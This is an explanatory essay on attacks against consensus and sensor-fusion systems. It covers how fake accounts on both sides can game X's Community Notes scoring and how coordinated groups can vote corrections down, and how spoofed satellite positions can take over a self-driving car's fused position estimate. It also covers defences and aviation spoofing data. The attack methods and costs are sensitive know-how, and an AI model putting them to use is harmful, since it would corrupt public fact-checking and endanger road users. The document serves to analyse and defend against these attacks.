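In Community Notes, volunteers on X write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each correction as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta uses the same kind of algorithm, and TikTok and Google run similar programmes. By January 2025, volunteers on X had given 126.9 million ratings to 1.85 million notes, and 7.9 per cent of the notes had the "Helpful" status that makes them public. Most of the others still needed more ratings.

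Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm. It is a form of matrix factorisation that predicts the rating user u will give to note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. The global mean μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and the rater intercept iᵤ is how much more or less generous this rater is than average. The rater factor fᵤ represents the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor fₙ represents the viewpoint the note appeals to. When the two have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. The algorithm finds the line along which raters disagree most without using any information about politics, and on X that line usually corresponds to left and right. The note intercept iₙ is the support that the other terms don't explain. It is the note's score, and a note generally needs more than 0.40 to become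 public.

As in other forms of matrix factorisation, the algorithm penalises large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalties as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. (The lead author, Bao Tran Truong, is not the Truong who wrote about malicious experts.) Because the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever it can and credits the note itself only with the rest.

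If the raters' own numbers stay fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings. Each rating is a point on a graph, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating minus μ and iᵤ on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's score. Selvam and colleagues use 0.17 as a typical value for both μ and iᵤ, which puts a "Helpful" rating at 0.66 on the vertical axis and a "Not Helpful" rating at −0.34.

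Suppose 70 people rate a note, which is about the average on X. If 35 have a viewpoint of −0.5, 35 have a viewpoint of +0.5, and all of them rate it helpful, the line is flat and the score is 0.57 after the penalty. If one side rates it helpful and the other does not, the line slopes steeply and the score is 0.14. Now suppose all 70 are at +0.5 and all rate it helpful. Without ratings from the other side, there is no way to tell whether the note's appeal is general or partisan, so the penalties determine the score. It comes out at 0.28, and the note stays hidden.

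### How an attacker can fake agreement

The rule stops an attacker who simply adds more votes. In the last example, three more helpful ratings from the same side would raise the score by less than 0.001, while three from people at −0.5 would raise it to 0.42, enough for this part of the algorithm to make the note public. Votes raise the score most when they come from the side that has not yet rated the note. A rater's side depends only on their past ratings, so an attacker can create accounts on both sides.

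Selvam and colleagues worked out how to do so in two stages. An attacker first assigns each account a viewpoint. For every note the account encounters, a formula predicts how a person with that viewpoint would rate it, and the account gives the nearest available rating. The formula needs the note's own factor and score, which X releases only after 48 hours, so the researchers trained a small model to estimate them from the note's text. In the second stage, all the accounts rate the target note helpful, which the algorithm counts as agreement between people who normally disagree. In a simulation, 100 accounts aimed for viewpoints between −0.5 and +0.5, and after 100 ratings each they were spread between about −0.4 and +0.4.

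The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old and added fake ratings one at a time, choosing the most effective rating at each step, until the note's score passed 0.40. The table shows how many notes needed fewer than ten added ratings. The middle column covers fake raters limited to the viewpoints reached in the simulation, and the last column covers fake raters allowed the wider range found among real users.

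| Notes with an original score below | Fake viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Fake viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

According to the abstract, an attacker could push up to 10.7 per cent of "lower quality notes" over the threshold. That figure is for the lower half of notes and the wider range of viewpoints. For the viewpoints the simulated accounts actually reached, it is 7.0 per cent. So few votes could not push any of the notes that raters had clearly rejected over the threshold. The attack works best on middling notes that already have some support, and an attacker who could choose among all hidden notes could push more than a quarter of them over the threshold.

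Coordinated ratings cost little to buy. Selvam and colleagues put the price of a phone number, which every rater must verify, at $3 a month, and the labour for one rating at about 5 cents. Ten accounts and ten votes would therefore cost $30.50. The accounts also need earlier ratings to establish their viewpoints. A hundred for each account would add $50, which is still little for a political campaign or a company. Waiting may be the greater obstacle, because accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate. An attacker can reuse accounts, but repeated use makes the group easier to detect.

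### Why a "Not Helpful" vote can raise a score

Because the method fits a straight line, a "not helpful" rating can also raise a note's score. Suppose again that 70 people who share a viewpoint rate a note helpful, but this time they are at −0.5. The score is still 0.28, and the line slopes downward from left to right because the algorithm attributes part of the support to the raters' viewpoint. It therefore predicts that people further to the left will like the note even more. If somebody at −1 then rates it not helpful, the left end of the line drops. The 70 ratings hold the line almost in place at −0.5, so it tilts and rises on the other side of that point. Its height at viewpoint zero, which is the note's score, goes up from 0.28 to 0.33.

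A helpful rating from the same person would have raised the score only to 0.29. In effect, the hostile vote counts as evidence that the note does not simply please that side, so the algorithm attributes more of the note's support to the note itself.

Selvam and colleagues derive the general condition. If the existing raters have mean viewpoint x̄ and variance s², and a new rater has viewpoint x, then "Not Helpful" does more for the score than "Helpful" when

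s² < x̄(x − x̄) − (1 + 1/N)λ

where N is the number of existing ratings and λ is the penalty on factors. The right-hand side is positive only if the new rater is on the same side as the others and further out. In the example it is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22, and the existing raters all have the same viewpoint, so their variance is 0 and the condition holds. The researchers expect such cases to be rare, and call the property undesirable. It complicates detection, because a search for accounts that praised the target note would miss an attacker who voted against it.

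### What X changed

X began looking for coordinated voting before this research appeared. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) quotes a May 2025 announcement that the algorithm would also look for coordination between note writers and raters. When it finds abnormally correlated ratings, it stops them from helping a note become public.

X uses several other checks, which Selvam and colleagues did not include in their tests. One recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. Another requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. This requirement would force the attacker in the example above to use four accounts instead of three, and an attacker with accounts spread across the spectrum will usually meet it anyway.

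In response to the two-stage attack, X added a filter based on ratings it requests. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also uses notifications and a special feed to ask some of them for ratings. The filter recalculates a note's score from the requested ratings alone, and X does not show the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. Attackers cannot choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked 1 per cent of accounts, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to have the same number of votes in the sample, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000.

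The hundredfold figure comes from the cost formula, not from a trial against attackers. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company, and a fifth was an intern there. These ties gave the project unusual access and let X install the filter before publication, but they also mean the people assessing the defence helped build it. The attack tests are easier to check because the ratings and code are public.

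### A few people with a lot of influence

An attacker needs so few votes partly because many notes depend on a small number of raters. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people up to December 2025. A fifth of the raters had given about 80 per cent of the ratings. When the researchers removed the ten most active people and ran the algorithm again, 4,587 of the 152,565 public notes, or 3 per cent, lost their status. Removing the top 10,000, about 0.8 per cent of raters, changed the results much more. (The paper gives this share as 0.007 per cent, which is a slip.)

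The most active raters were the most partisan. The researchers estimated each person's leaning from ratings of notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts. Raters fell into two camps in every group they reported, but the gap was wider among the most active tenth than among occasional raters. Heavy raters also returned repeatedly to the same authors.

The experiment shows that someone who took over a handful of very active accounts, or persuaded their owners to stop rating, could change the status of thousands of notes. It does not show that the owners are dishonest. Someone who rates notes all day may be a sincere enthusiast, and removing thousands of honest ratings would also leave some notes short of support. Comparing this result with the removal of an equal number of randomly chosen ratings would show how much of the effect depends on who these raters are and how much on the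 number of ratings they submit.

Note writing is also becoming concentrated. Since late 2025, X has allowed automated accounts to write Community Notes, though people still rate them. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 such accounts wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes and 13.9 per cent of those that became public. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters accepted 88.8 per cent of those written by automated accounts and 68.5 per cent of those written by people. The institute warns that a few operators, most of them unknown, could give the notes a consistent slant, but it reports no case of this.

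### Voting accurate notes down

The same method can also hide a good note. Many people have more reason to hide a correction to something they or their allies have posted than to publish a bad note. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of well-placed votes could bring many public notes back below the threshold.

Truong and colleagues studied this kind of suppression with simulated raters. Researchers cannot use real ratings to measure how often the algorithm hides good notes, because nobody has an independent record of which notes are good. The team simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known qualities and viewpoints, generated about 1.84 million ratings distributed as on X, and ran X's published algorithm on them. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished in most conditions. In a smaller test where every rater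 rated every note, it missed only 1.3 per cent, so many of the errors seem to come from notes having too few ratings.

The researchers then added two types of bad rater. The indiscriminate type marks down any note good enough to be published and otherwise rates honestly. When about 12 per cent of raters behaved like this all the time, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The coordinated type marks down good notes only if they lean to one side. When about 20 per cent of raters were of this type, they suppressed all the helpful notes they targeted and had almost no effect on the other side's notes. When honest raters were polarised, or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint, the share of coordinated raters needed to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes fell to as little as 5 per cent.

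The collapse is sudden because of how X's algorithm filters raters. It discards those whose votes agree with the final status of notes less than two-thirds of the time. This catches most bad raters when there are few of them, but once there are enough to change the final statuses, their votes match the outcome and they pass as reliable. In the theory of expert advice, the learner sees the true outcome after every round and can use it to detect liars. Community Notes has no such outcome, so it can judge its raters only by a consensus that they themselves produce.

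The indiscriminate bad rater is the attacker in this research most like the malicious expert. This rater knows which notes are good, rates honestly when lying would achieve nothing, and wants the system to fail in general. The simulation assumes that such raters exist, without evidence.

The simulation scatters its bad raters over all the notes. Each note has about 92 ratings on average, so a bad-rater share of 5 to 20 per cent corresponds to roughly 5 to 18 bad votes per note. A group that chose its targets would probably need only about that many accounts, rather than the tens of thousands that the same share of all raters on X would mean. This agrees with the small numbers in *Gaming Consensus*. The simulated raters behave exactly as the algorithm assumes, each with a viewpoint described by a single number. Real people are more complicated, so the true thresholds could be higher or lower.

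### Campaigns on X

Two investigations have found people attempting this on X. The publication Indicator identified five accounts that worked to remove corrections from 84 posts by Conservative politicians, including Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, during the 2024 British general election. The accounts marked down 97 per cent of the corrective notes on these posts. They also wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two were active almost only during the election. An unusually high share of the public notes on these posts later disappeared.

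Five enthusiastic Conservatives who had never met might well reject the same notes, so the voting pattern alone is weak evidence of coordination. The repeated wording and the timing are harder to explain by chance. It is less certain that the group caused the notes to disappear, because other people also rated them and notes on partisan posts tend to be contested. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and nothing in its report suggests that anyone paid them. It also says that some of their arguments were correct and some of their attempts failed.

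In the other case, the organiser acted openly. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), by Columbia University's Tow Center, a journalism research centre, describes how a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note corrected the channel's claim on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. It had become public about three hours after it was written, and was no longer public about a day after the appeal. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

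The intention here is beyond doubt, but the effect is again uncertain because nobody knows how many subscribers were eligible to rate notes or how many did. The subscribers were also real people with their own rating histories, and discarding real users' votes because someone encouraged them to vote is harder to justify than banning fake accounts.

In both cases the participants wanted particular corrections to disappear, but most of X's known defences are meant to stop doubtful notes from becoming public. The filter based on solicited ratings, the check that leaves out the most active raters and the minimum number of votes from each side can all block a doubtful note, but none of them restores a sound note that an organised group has voted down. The search for correlated ratings could do so if it removed the group's votes altogether, but in May 2025 X promised only that such votes would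 not help a note to become public. X does keep some public notes visible until their score falls to 0.39, slightly below the original threshold of 0.40, and it fixes a note's status after two weeks. A campaign against a correction therefore has to act quickly, and the appeal on Telegram came within hours.

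## How a false sensor reading takes over a fused estimate

A moving vehicle's navigation system never has the vehicle's exact position, just as Community Notes never has a record of which notes are truly good. The navigation system can only compare each new reading with readings from other sensors and with its own previous estimate. A false reading that shifts the estimate therefore also shifts the standard the system uses to check later readings.

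### One cycle of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter combines readings over time by repeating three steps. It first forecasts the vehicle's position from the last estimate and the measured motion. A car at the 100-metre mark that is travelling at 20 metres per second should be at 120 metres a second later. The filter then compares this forecast with a new reading, for example from a satellite receiver. The difference between the two is the residual. Finally, the filter corrects the forecast by a fraction of the residual, and this fraction is the gain, K:

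new estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the filter's forecast, and R is the variance of the reading. This is inverse-variance weighting again, with the forecast as one of the two sources. The reading has weight K and the forecast has weight 1 − K.

If P = 4 and R = 1 (in square metres), the weights are 0.8 for the satellite reading and 0.2 for the forecast. Suppose the car is at 120 metres, as forecast, but an attacker spoofs the satellite receiver by feeding it a counterfeit signal, and the receiver reports 130 metres. The new estimate is 120 + 0.8 × 10 = 128 metres, so a 10-metre error in the satellite position moves the fused position by 8 metres.

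The filter also updates its variance from P = 4 to (1 − K) × P = 0.8. The reading does not appear in this formula, so the variance falls by the same amount whether the reading is true or false. The estimate is now 8 metres wrong, while the filter's typical error, calculated from its variance, is about 0.9 metres. Unlike the multiplicative weights rule, the basic Kalman filter does not penalise a source for being wrong, because it never receives the true value to compare with the reading.

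### What a residual test misses

Designers usually add a residual test, which rejects any reading too far from the forecast. The common version squares the residual, divides the square by P + R, and rejects the reading if the result exceeds 3.84. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one honest reading in twenty fails. In the example above, the result is 100/5 = 20, so the filter would discard the false position and the estimate would stay at 120 metres. With these variances, the test rejects any reading more than about 4.4 metres from the forecast.

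A slow drift passes the test. Suppose the satellite position is wrong by 1 metre in the first cycle, 2 in the second and so on, and that P returns to 4 before each reading. The first reading moves the estimate by 0.8 metres. The second is 2 metres off, but the forecast is already 0.8 metres off in the same direction, so the residual is only 1.2 metres. The residual then levels off at 1.25 metres, well inside the limit. After ten cycles the estimate is 9.75 metres wrong, a larger error than the sudden jump would have caused with no test. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes the same difficulty, in which each satellite reading can look plausible while the disagreement with the vehicle's measured motion slowly builds up.

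The drift passes the test easily here because the forecast is uncertain and the gain is high. If P were 0.11 instead of 4, the gain would be 0.1 and the limit about 2.1 metres. The estimate would then follow the false readings so slowly that the third would be 2.7 metres from the forecast and fail the test. Keeping the forecast precise therefore protects the filter, and a second accurate position sensor does this well.

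### The takeover effect

Many self-driving cars have such a sensor in LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software can find the car's position by matching the resulting points to a detailed map. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested how well this protects a car whose satellite receiver is under attack. They studied the fusion system in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The system's developers had reported an error of only 5.4 centimetres. Apollo takes a satellite position once a second and a LiDAR position five times a second, so several honest corrections follow each false reading.

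The researchers first searched for the most damaging series of false satellite positions in ten-second stretches of driving. On a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, in 76 per cent of the stretches even the worst series could not move the estimate by 0.895 metres, the distance that would put a car off a local road. In simulated data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 0.076 metres.

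But in 14 per cent of the recorded stretches, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The filter had begun to reject the LiDAR positions in these stretches, so the only source of position still correcting the estimate was the satellite receiver, which the attacker controlled. Shen and colleagues called this the take-over effect.

The residual test shuts out the honest sensor because it measures how far a reading is from the forecast, not from the true position. Suppose the forecast and the LiDAR position each have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The test then rejects any LiDAR position more than 28 centimetres from the forecast. If false satellite readings pull the forecast 30 centimetres to the right, the test rejects a perfectly accurate LiDAR position and the one after it.

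A false reading can get that far only when the filter is vulnerable. When the forecast is uncertain, the gain for the false reading goes up. When the LiDAR software reports a large uncertainty, perhaps because of an outdated map or bad weather, the gain for the honest correction goes down. Shen and colleagues found that the odds of a takeover were about 21 times as high when the filter's initial uncertainty was large, and about 12 times as high when the LiDAR's uncertainty was large. The correlations were moderate, at 0.42 and 0.44, so uncertainty makes a takeover much more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

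In the theory, the malicious expert can lie without losing weight whenever the honest expert is wrong. An attacker on the road has a similar opportunity when the honest sensor is imprecise. But the honest expert keeps some weight and regains more as outcomes arrive, whereas a takeover reduces the honest sensor's weight to zero for as long as the false position holds.

The car moves in the opposite direction to the error. If the fused position drifts to the right of the lane, the steering corrects to the left, and a car that was in the middle of its lane heads toward oncoming traffic. Obstacle detection software does not prevent this, because Apollo and most similar systems rely on the positioning software to detect when a car is leaving its lane.

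### How often the attack works

An attacker outside the car cannot see the filter's uncertainty. In the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker infers it from how the car moves, and makes large false changes only once the filter seems to be in a weak period. On the Sunnyvale recording, this attack would have taken the car off the road in 98.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 10.1 per cent for a version that did not wait for a weak period and 3.7 per cent for random false positions.

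Later work has revised both the 2020 paper's explanation and its numbers. In *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found an effect of the vehicle's motion that the earlier analysis had not detected. In their simulations, the filter relied more on satellite positions as the car accelerated, and false positions caused larger errors at higher cruising speeds. They designed an attack around these conditions and compared it with the 2020 method.

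| Attack | Conditions | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | Best settings for each of six recordings | at least 97% | at least 91.3% |
| 2020 method | Settings chosen from other recordings | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| 2020 method | One recording, with errors three times the expected size | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| 2020 method, retested in 2025 | One dataset, with similar added errors | 59.5% | 45.5% |
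| 2025 method | Same retest | 82.0% | 73.5% |

Other papers tend to repeat the first row, but it assumes that the attacker already has the best settings for the particular drive. The second row is a fairer estimate, because a real attacker would have to choose the settings beforehand. The retest's much lower result may be due partly to the choice of settings, since the 2020 method is sensitive to them, and partly to the different test conditions. The retest was also run by the rival method's designers. Still, a success rate of 45 to 60 per cent within about half a minute would be alarming in a car.

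In *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation Against GPS Spoofing*, Liu and Wang (2025) designed a different attack that evades the same residual test and causes the vehicle to leave the road.

### Why two kinds of sensor were expected to protect each other

Fusion also helps a car recognise what is around it. A camera records colour and texture, which help tell a pedestrian from a post, but it measures distance poorly. LiDAR measures distance precisely but records only a scatter of points. Some systems detect objects separately in each sensor's data and then compare the results. Others fuse earlier by projecting each laser point onto the camera image, attaching the visual information there, and passing the enriched points to a neural network that marks the objects.

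Cameras and LiDAR rely on different physics, so engineers expected them to protect each other. A trick of light that deceives a camera creates no laser points, and an attacker who adds false laser points doesn't put a matching object in the camera image. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), note that the camera may also still detect an object that an attacker has erased from the LiDAR data. *Agent-OBJ* (2026), a study of deceptive objects on the road, treats fused systems as harder to attack than single sensors, but cites recent evidence that disturbing one sensor can still corrupt the fused result.

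One reason is that the sensors do not check each other on everything. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that falsified only LiDAR data, in a carefully chosen region, and made those data dominate the fused result. If the camera sees a real car straight ahead, it confirms that a car is in that direction but offers little evidence against false laser points that put the car at the wrong distance.

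A false reading can also take over because a neural network may rely much more on one sensor than on the other. The network learns how to combine its inputs from examples, nearly all of them honest, and what it learns is spread over millions of weights, so an engineer can't read it directly as they can a Kalman filter's gain. Zhou (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. Moderate disturbances to the camera images were enough to badly damage the systems' ability to detect objects and estimate their distance, and the radar did not make up for the systems' dependence on the camera.

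### When both sensors agree on something false

An attacker could also try to deceive both sensors in the same way. Khan and Hasan tested this in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), using 400 scenes from KITTI, a widely used public driving dataset. They added a fake car to half of the scenes and a fake pedestrian to the other half. Each fake object appeared in the camera image and as a matching cluster of laser points, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They counted an attack as successful if the detection software reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

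The software accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5 per cent), including 88 per cent of the cars and 83 per cent of the pedestrians. The average confidence was 0.75 for cars but 0.56 for pedestrians, not far above the acceptance threshold.

Khan and Hasan produced these effects by editing the data, not by deceiving real sensors. They assumed an attacker could create both illusions perfectly. On a road, the two illusions would have to appear within a fraction of a second of each other and stay aligned as the car moved. Sunlight, weather and sensor noise would also interfere. Khan and Hasan acknowledge these difficulties and leave the physical test to future work.

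It is also unclear how much the agreement between the sensors contributed. The phantoms were copies of real cars and pedestrians from other scenes, so a good detector ought to recognise most of them. The detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for laser points alone. Khan and Hasan do not report altering only the LiDAR data or placing the two phantoms in different positions. If altering the LiDAR data alone had achieved 85 per cent, the camera would have provided no protection. The experiment shows that this software has no defence against well-made false data, but not that such data can defeat a working cross-check between sensors.

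The underlying argument is still sound. A consistency check detects only disagreement, so two false readings that match count as confirming each other. An attacker with Community Notes accounts in both of the opposing groups of raters exploits the same weakness.

### Which errors reach the driving

Most attack studies stop once a sensor or detector has produced a wrong output. A car then uses that output to track objects over time, predict their movements, plan a route and control its steering and speed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how each kind of error could pass through these stages.

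They found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning had been tested against a system with sensor fusion. The other 55 may or may not work against such a system. Based on their analysis, the table summarises the conditions under which some common errors affect a car.

| Error | What else has to be true | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite position | The false position dominates the fusion and the error continues | The car leaves its lane |
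| Phantom object | It outweighs the other sensors, lasts for several moments and appears close | Unnecessary braking |
| Hidden object | It stays hidden from moment to moment, and no other sensor reveals it | Collision |
| Misread traffic sign | The car has no map that contradicts it, and the sign matters at that place | Broken traffic rule |
| Delayed detection | Another vehicle is near enough, and moving in such a way, that the delay matters | Collision |

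An attacker often has to maintain the deception across frames, because tracking software ignores an object that appears for a single frame and remembers one that briefly disappears. A phantom object must also seem close to cause hard braking, but nearby objects return many laser points and are the hardest to fake. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, creating a false object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

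Ordinary engineering choices can block an attack too. Earlier studies found ways to make a neural network in Apollo mispredict other vehicles' movements. But Apollo uses that network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out would therefore have no effect in Apollo, even if it worked on the network alone.

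Later stages can also magnify an error. A phantom car at a medium distance may cause no reaction by itself, but if it appears to be moving towards the vehicle's path, the prediction software may forecast a collision and the vehicle may brake hard. Errors in the vehicle's own position spread especially widely because other software uses that position to locate everything else. In one demonstration on recorded data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted the vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre, and the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. In another, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the fused detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

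Satellite spoofing has an unusually direct route through these stages because it needs neither a convincing phantom nor a particular traffic situation. A car with a wrong position estimate will steer wrongly even on an ordinary road. The main obstacle is sensor fusion, which is why the takeover effect matters so much. These conclusions rest on expert judgement, not measured probabilities. Fifteen researchers in the field checked a sample of the analyses and mostly agreed with them, though only 53 per cent were satisfied with how the method represented uncertainty.

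### Checks against something the attacker does not control

The residual test fails against a slow drift because its reference point drifts along with the false readings. A better check compares the estimate with something fixed. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the painted lines on the road, which many ordinary cars already detect with cameras to help drivers stay in lane. A car can use these lines to measure how far it is from the middle of its lane, though not to identify which street it is on.

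Their system calculates this distance twice, once from the fused position and a map and once from the camera. It then keeps a running total:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + |dₙ| − b)

Here dₙ is the difference between the two distances and b is an allowance for normal disagreement. The researchers set b at 0.6 metres, because the difference always stayed below that in normal driving, and raised an alarm when the total exceeded 0.1 metres. A difference of 0.8 metres triggers the alarm at once. A difference of 0.65 metres adds 0.05 metres to the total with each reading and triggers the alarm at the third. A smaller error can go unnoticed, but it cannot keep growing as it can under the residual test.

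The check caught all 562 simulated attacks before the car touched the edge of its lane, and it raised no false alarms in normal driving. It cannot work where there are no lane markings, such as at junctions. This gap seems small, because only 15 of the 1,813 attack attempts the researchers examined reached their goal in such places, and an attacker cannot choose when a takeover will occur.

An attacker who knew about the check could try to stay just below the alarm threshold. The researchers calculated that the car could then end up 0.7 metres off course, roughly at the edge of its lane. If the attacker could also exploit moments when the camera was wrong, the deviation rose to 0.99 metres for an average camera error and 1.29 metres for a rare large one. They considered this safe because they assumed that an attack on a local road had to move the car 1.3 metres to succeed. The 2020 study,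 which assumed narrower roads, had used 0.895 metres. By that standard, an attacker with unusually detailed knowledge of the camera's errors could succeed, so the protection depends on road width.

After detecting the attack, a driverless car still has to stop without knowing exactly where it is. On one motorway recording, a car that braked but kept steering by the fused position would still have drifted past the attacker's goal in more than three-quarters of cases. Shen, Luo and colleagues therefore combined the fused position with the camera's during braking, and gave less weight to whichever was pushing the car further out of its lane. The weights depended only partly on each source's reported uncertainty, since an attacker can falsify that too. With this method, every simulated car stopped within its lane. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard, however, and that may be enough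 for an attacker who only wants to cause disruption.

Another check is whether the readings are physically consistent. If the satellite positions imply that a car moved 3 metres sideways but its motion sensors recorded no such movement, something is wrong. Engineers had used this idea successfully on drones, comparing the reported position with the one the control commands should have produced. When Shen, Luo and colleagues tried a leading version on cars, it did little better than guessing. An attack on a drone might aim for an error of 50 metres, but an error of half a metre can take a car out of its lane, and a car's motion at speed or on a bend is hard to predict that precisely.

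More recent methods track how the disagreement develops over time. Sabir and colleagues' system follows the gap between the distance implied by satellite readings and the distance implied by onboard sensors. On two of three real driving datasets, it had the best F1 scores of the methods compared, 0.95 and 0.98. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

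But a false track can be physically consistent. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that a sophisticated attacker could match it to both the vehicle's real movements and the road network. The false track would then pass any test that checks only for numerical contradictions. Such an attacker would need to know the vehicle's position and intended route, and would have less freedom to choose where the vehicle appears to be. A check that sometimes fails can therefore still limit the damage, because it restricts which false positions the attacker can use.

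### From recordings to the road

The researchers changed the satellite data inside the software, because broadcasting false satellite signals is generally illegal and could endanger others. None of them attacked a self-driving car in traffic. Shen, Won and colleagues used recordings and a simulator. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested their defence on a car-sized vehicle in a car park, at no more than 4 metres per second (about 14 kilometres per hour). The lane positions in that test came from a map and the vehicle's true location, not from a camera, so the test examined the defence's response to an attack more than its ability to detect one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used simulated satellite signals to make a real vehicle hit a kerb on a closed road, also at up to 4 metres per second.

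Some of these shortcuts make the attack easier and others make it harder. Editing the data gives the attacker more precise control than a real signal would, and omits any defences in the receiver. But five of the six recordings in the 2020 study lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR software needs, so the researchers substituted perfect LiDAR positions, which made the attack harder than it would be with a real LiDAR. Success rates from such tests are therefore better for comparing attacks and defences than for estimating the danger on a particular road. Larger shared tests should make those comparisons more reliable. For example, *ATLAS* (2026) adds and removes laser points in real driving sequences from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, within limits based on what attack hardware can do. It applies the same attacks to many detectors, including ones that fuse camera and LiDAR.

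False satellite positions have affected ships and aircraft in service, so the first step of the attack is realistic. It is much harder to judge whether the remaining steps would work on today's robotaxis. In 2020, Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software the researchers could obtain, and they could not determine whether companies such as Waymo were vulnerable to the same attack.

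## Spoofed positions and tampered instruments in daily use

Most real cases involve satellite navigation. The satellites' signals are very weak by the time they reach a receiver, and their civilian format is public, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver stops producing a position, so the navigation system loses a source, whereas a spoofed receiver remains in use as a source but calculates a false position or time.

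The difference matters because a crew usually notices when a position disappears. The International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO, is the United Nations agency for aviation. ICAO's *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI* warns that a receiver may not detect spoofing at all. (GNSS is the general term for systems such as GPS, and RFI stands for radio-frequency interference.)

### How many flights receive false positions

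OPSGROUP, a membership organisation of pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers, says in its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) that an average of 1,500 flights a day encountered spoofing by the summer of 2024, compared with 300 a day in the first half of the year. This count is much cited, but the lower number is doubtful, because an earlier OPSGROUP bulletin, *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (2024), gave 200 a day for the first quarter and about 900 for the second, an average of 550. On either basis, the number more than doubled within months. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, credits the same workgroup with more than 3,000 a day, but that figure includes jamming.

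More recent figures are lower than the 2024 peak, though they may not measure quite the same thing as OPSGROUP's. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave an average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025, according to FlightSafety International's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S.* In April 2026, Benoit Figuet, a researcher in Zurich, told ABC 17 News that GPS interference of any kind affected around 900 flights a day. Spoofing is still far more common than it was in 2023, with incidents up 193 per cent by 2025 and jamming up 67 per cent, according to findings by the airline association IATA reported in Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026).

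Counts based on formal incident reports miss most of this spoofing. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a figure from EASA, the European regulator, of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, or about 16 a day, with a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or roughly 820 a day. ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters* (2026) records that by May 2025 the agency's regional office in Asia had received no incident reports for a year. After the office asked again, Thailand sent compiled data and India sent hundreds of separate forms, which the office had no means of processing.

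In 2003, ICAO's experts considered spoofing too difficult to be a serious threat and expected normal procedures to catch it. Cheap equipment has since made spoofing easier, but few of the people transmitting false signals seem interested in airliners. CANSO states that civil operators are not direct targets and suffer mainly because they fly over or near conflict zones. An expert quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* says that state-owned spoofers are powerful and have a long range, and that their signals spill over large areas. Unlike a malicious expert, which chooses when to lie in order to hurt one forecaster, a military transmitter broadcasts the same false signal to every receiver in range, and its operator may not know which airliners are listening.

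### How a false position spreads through an aircraft

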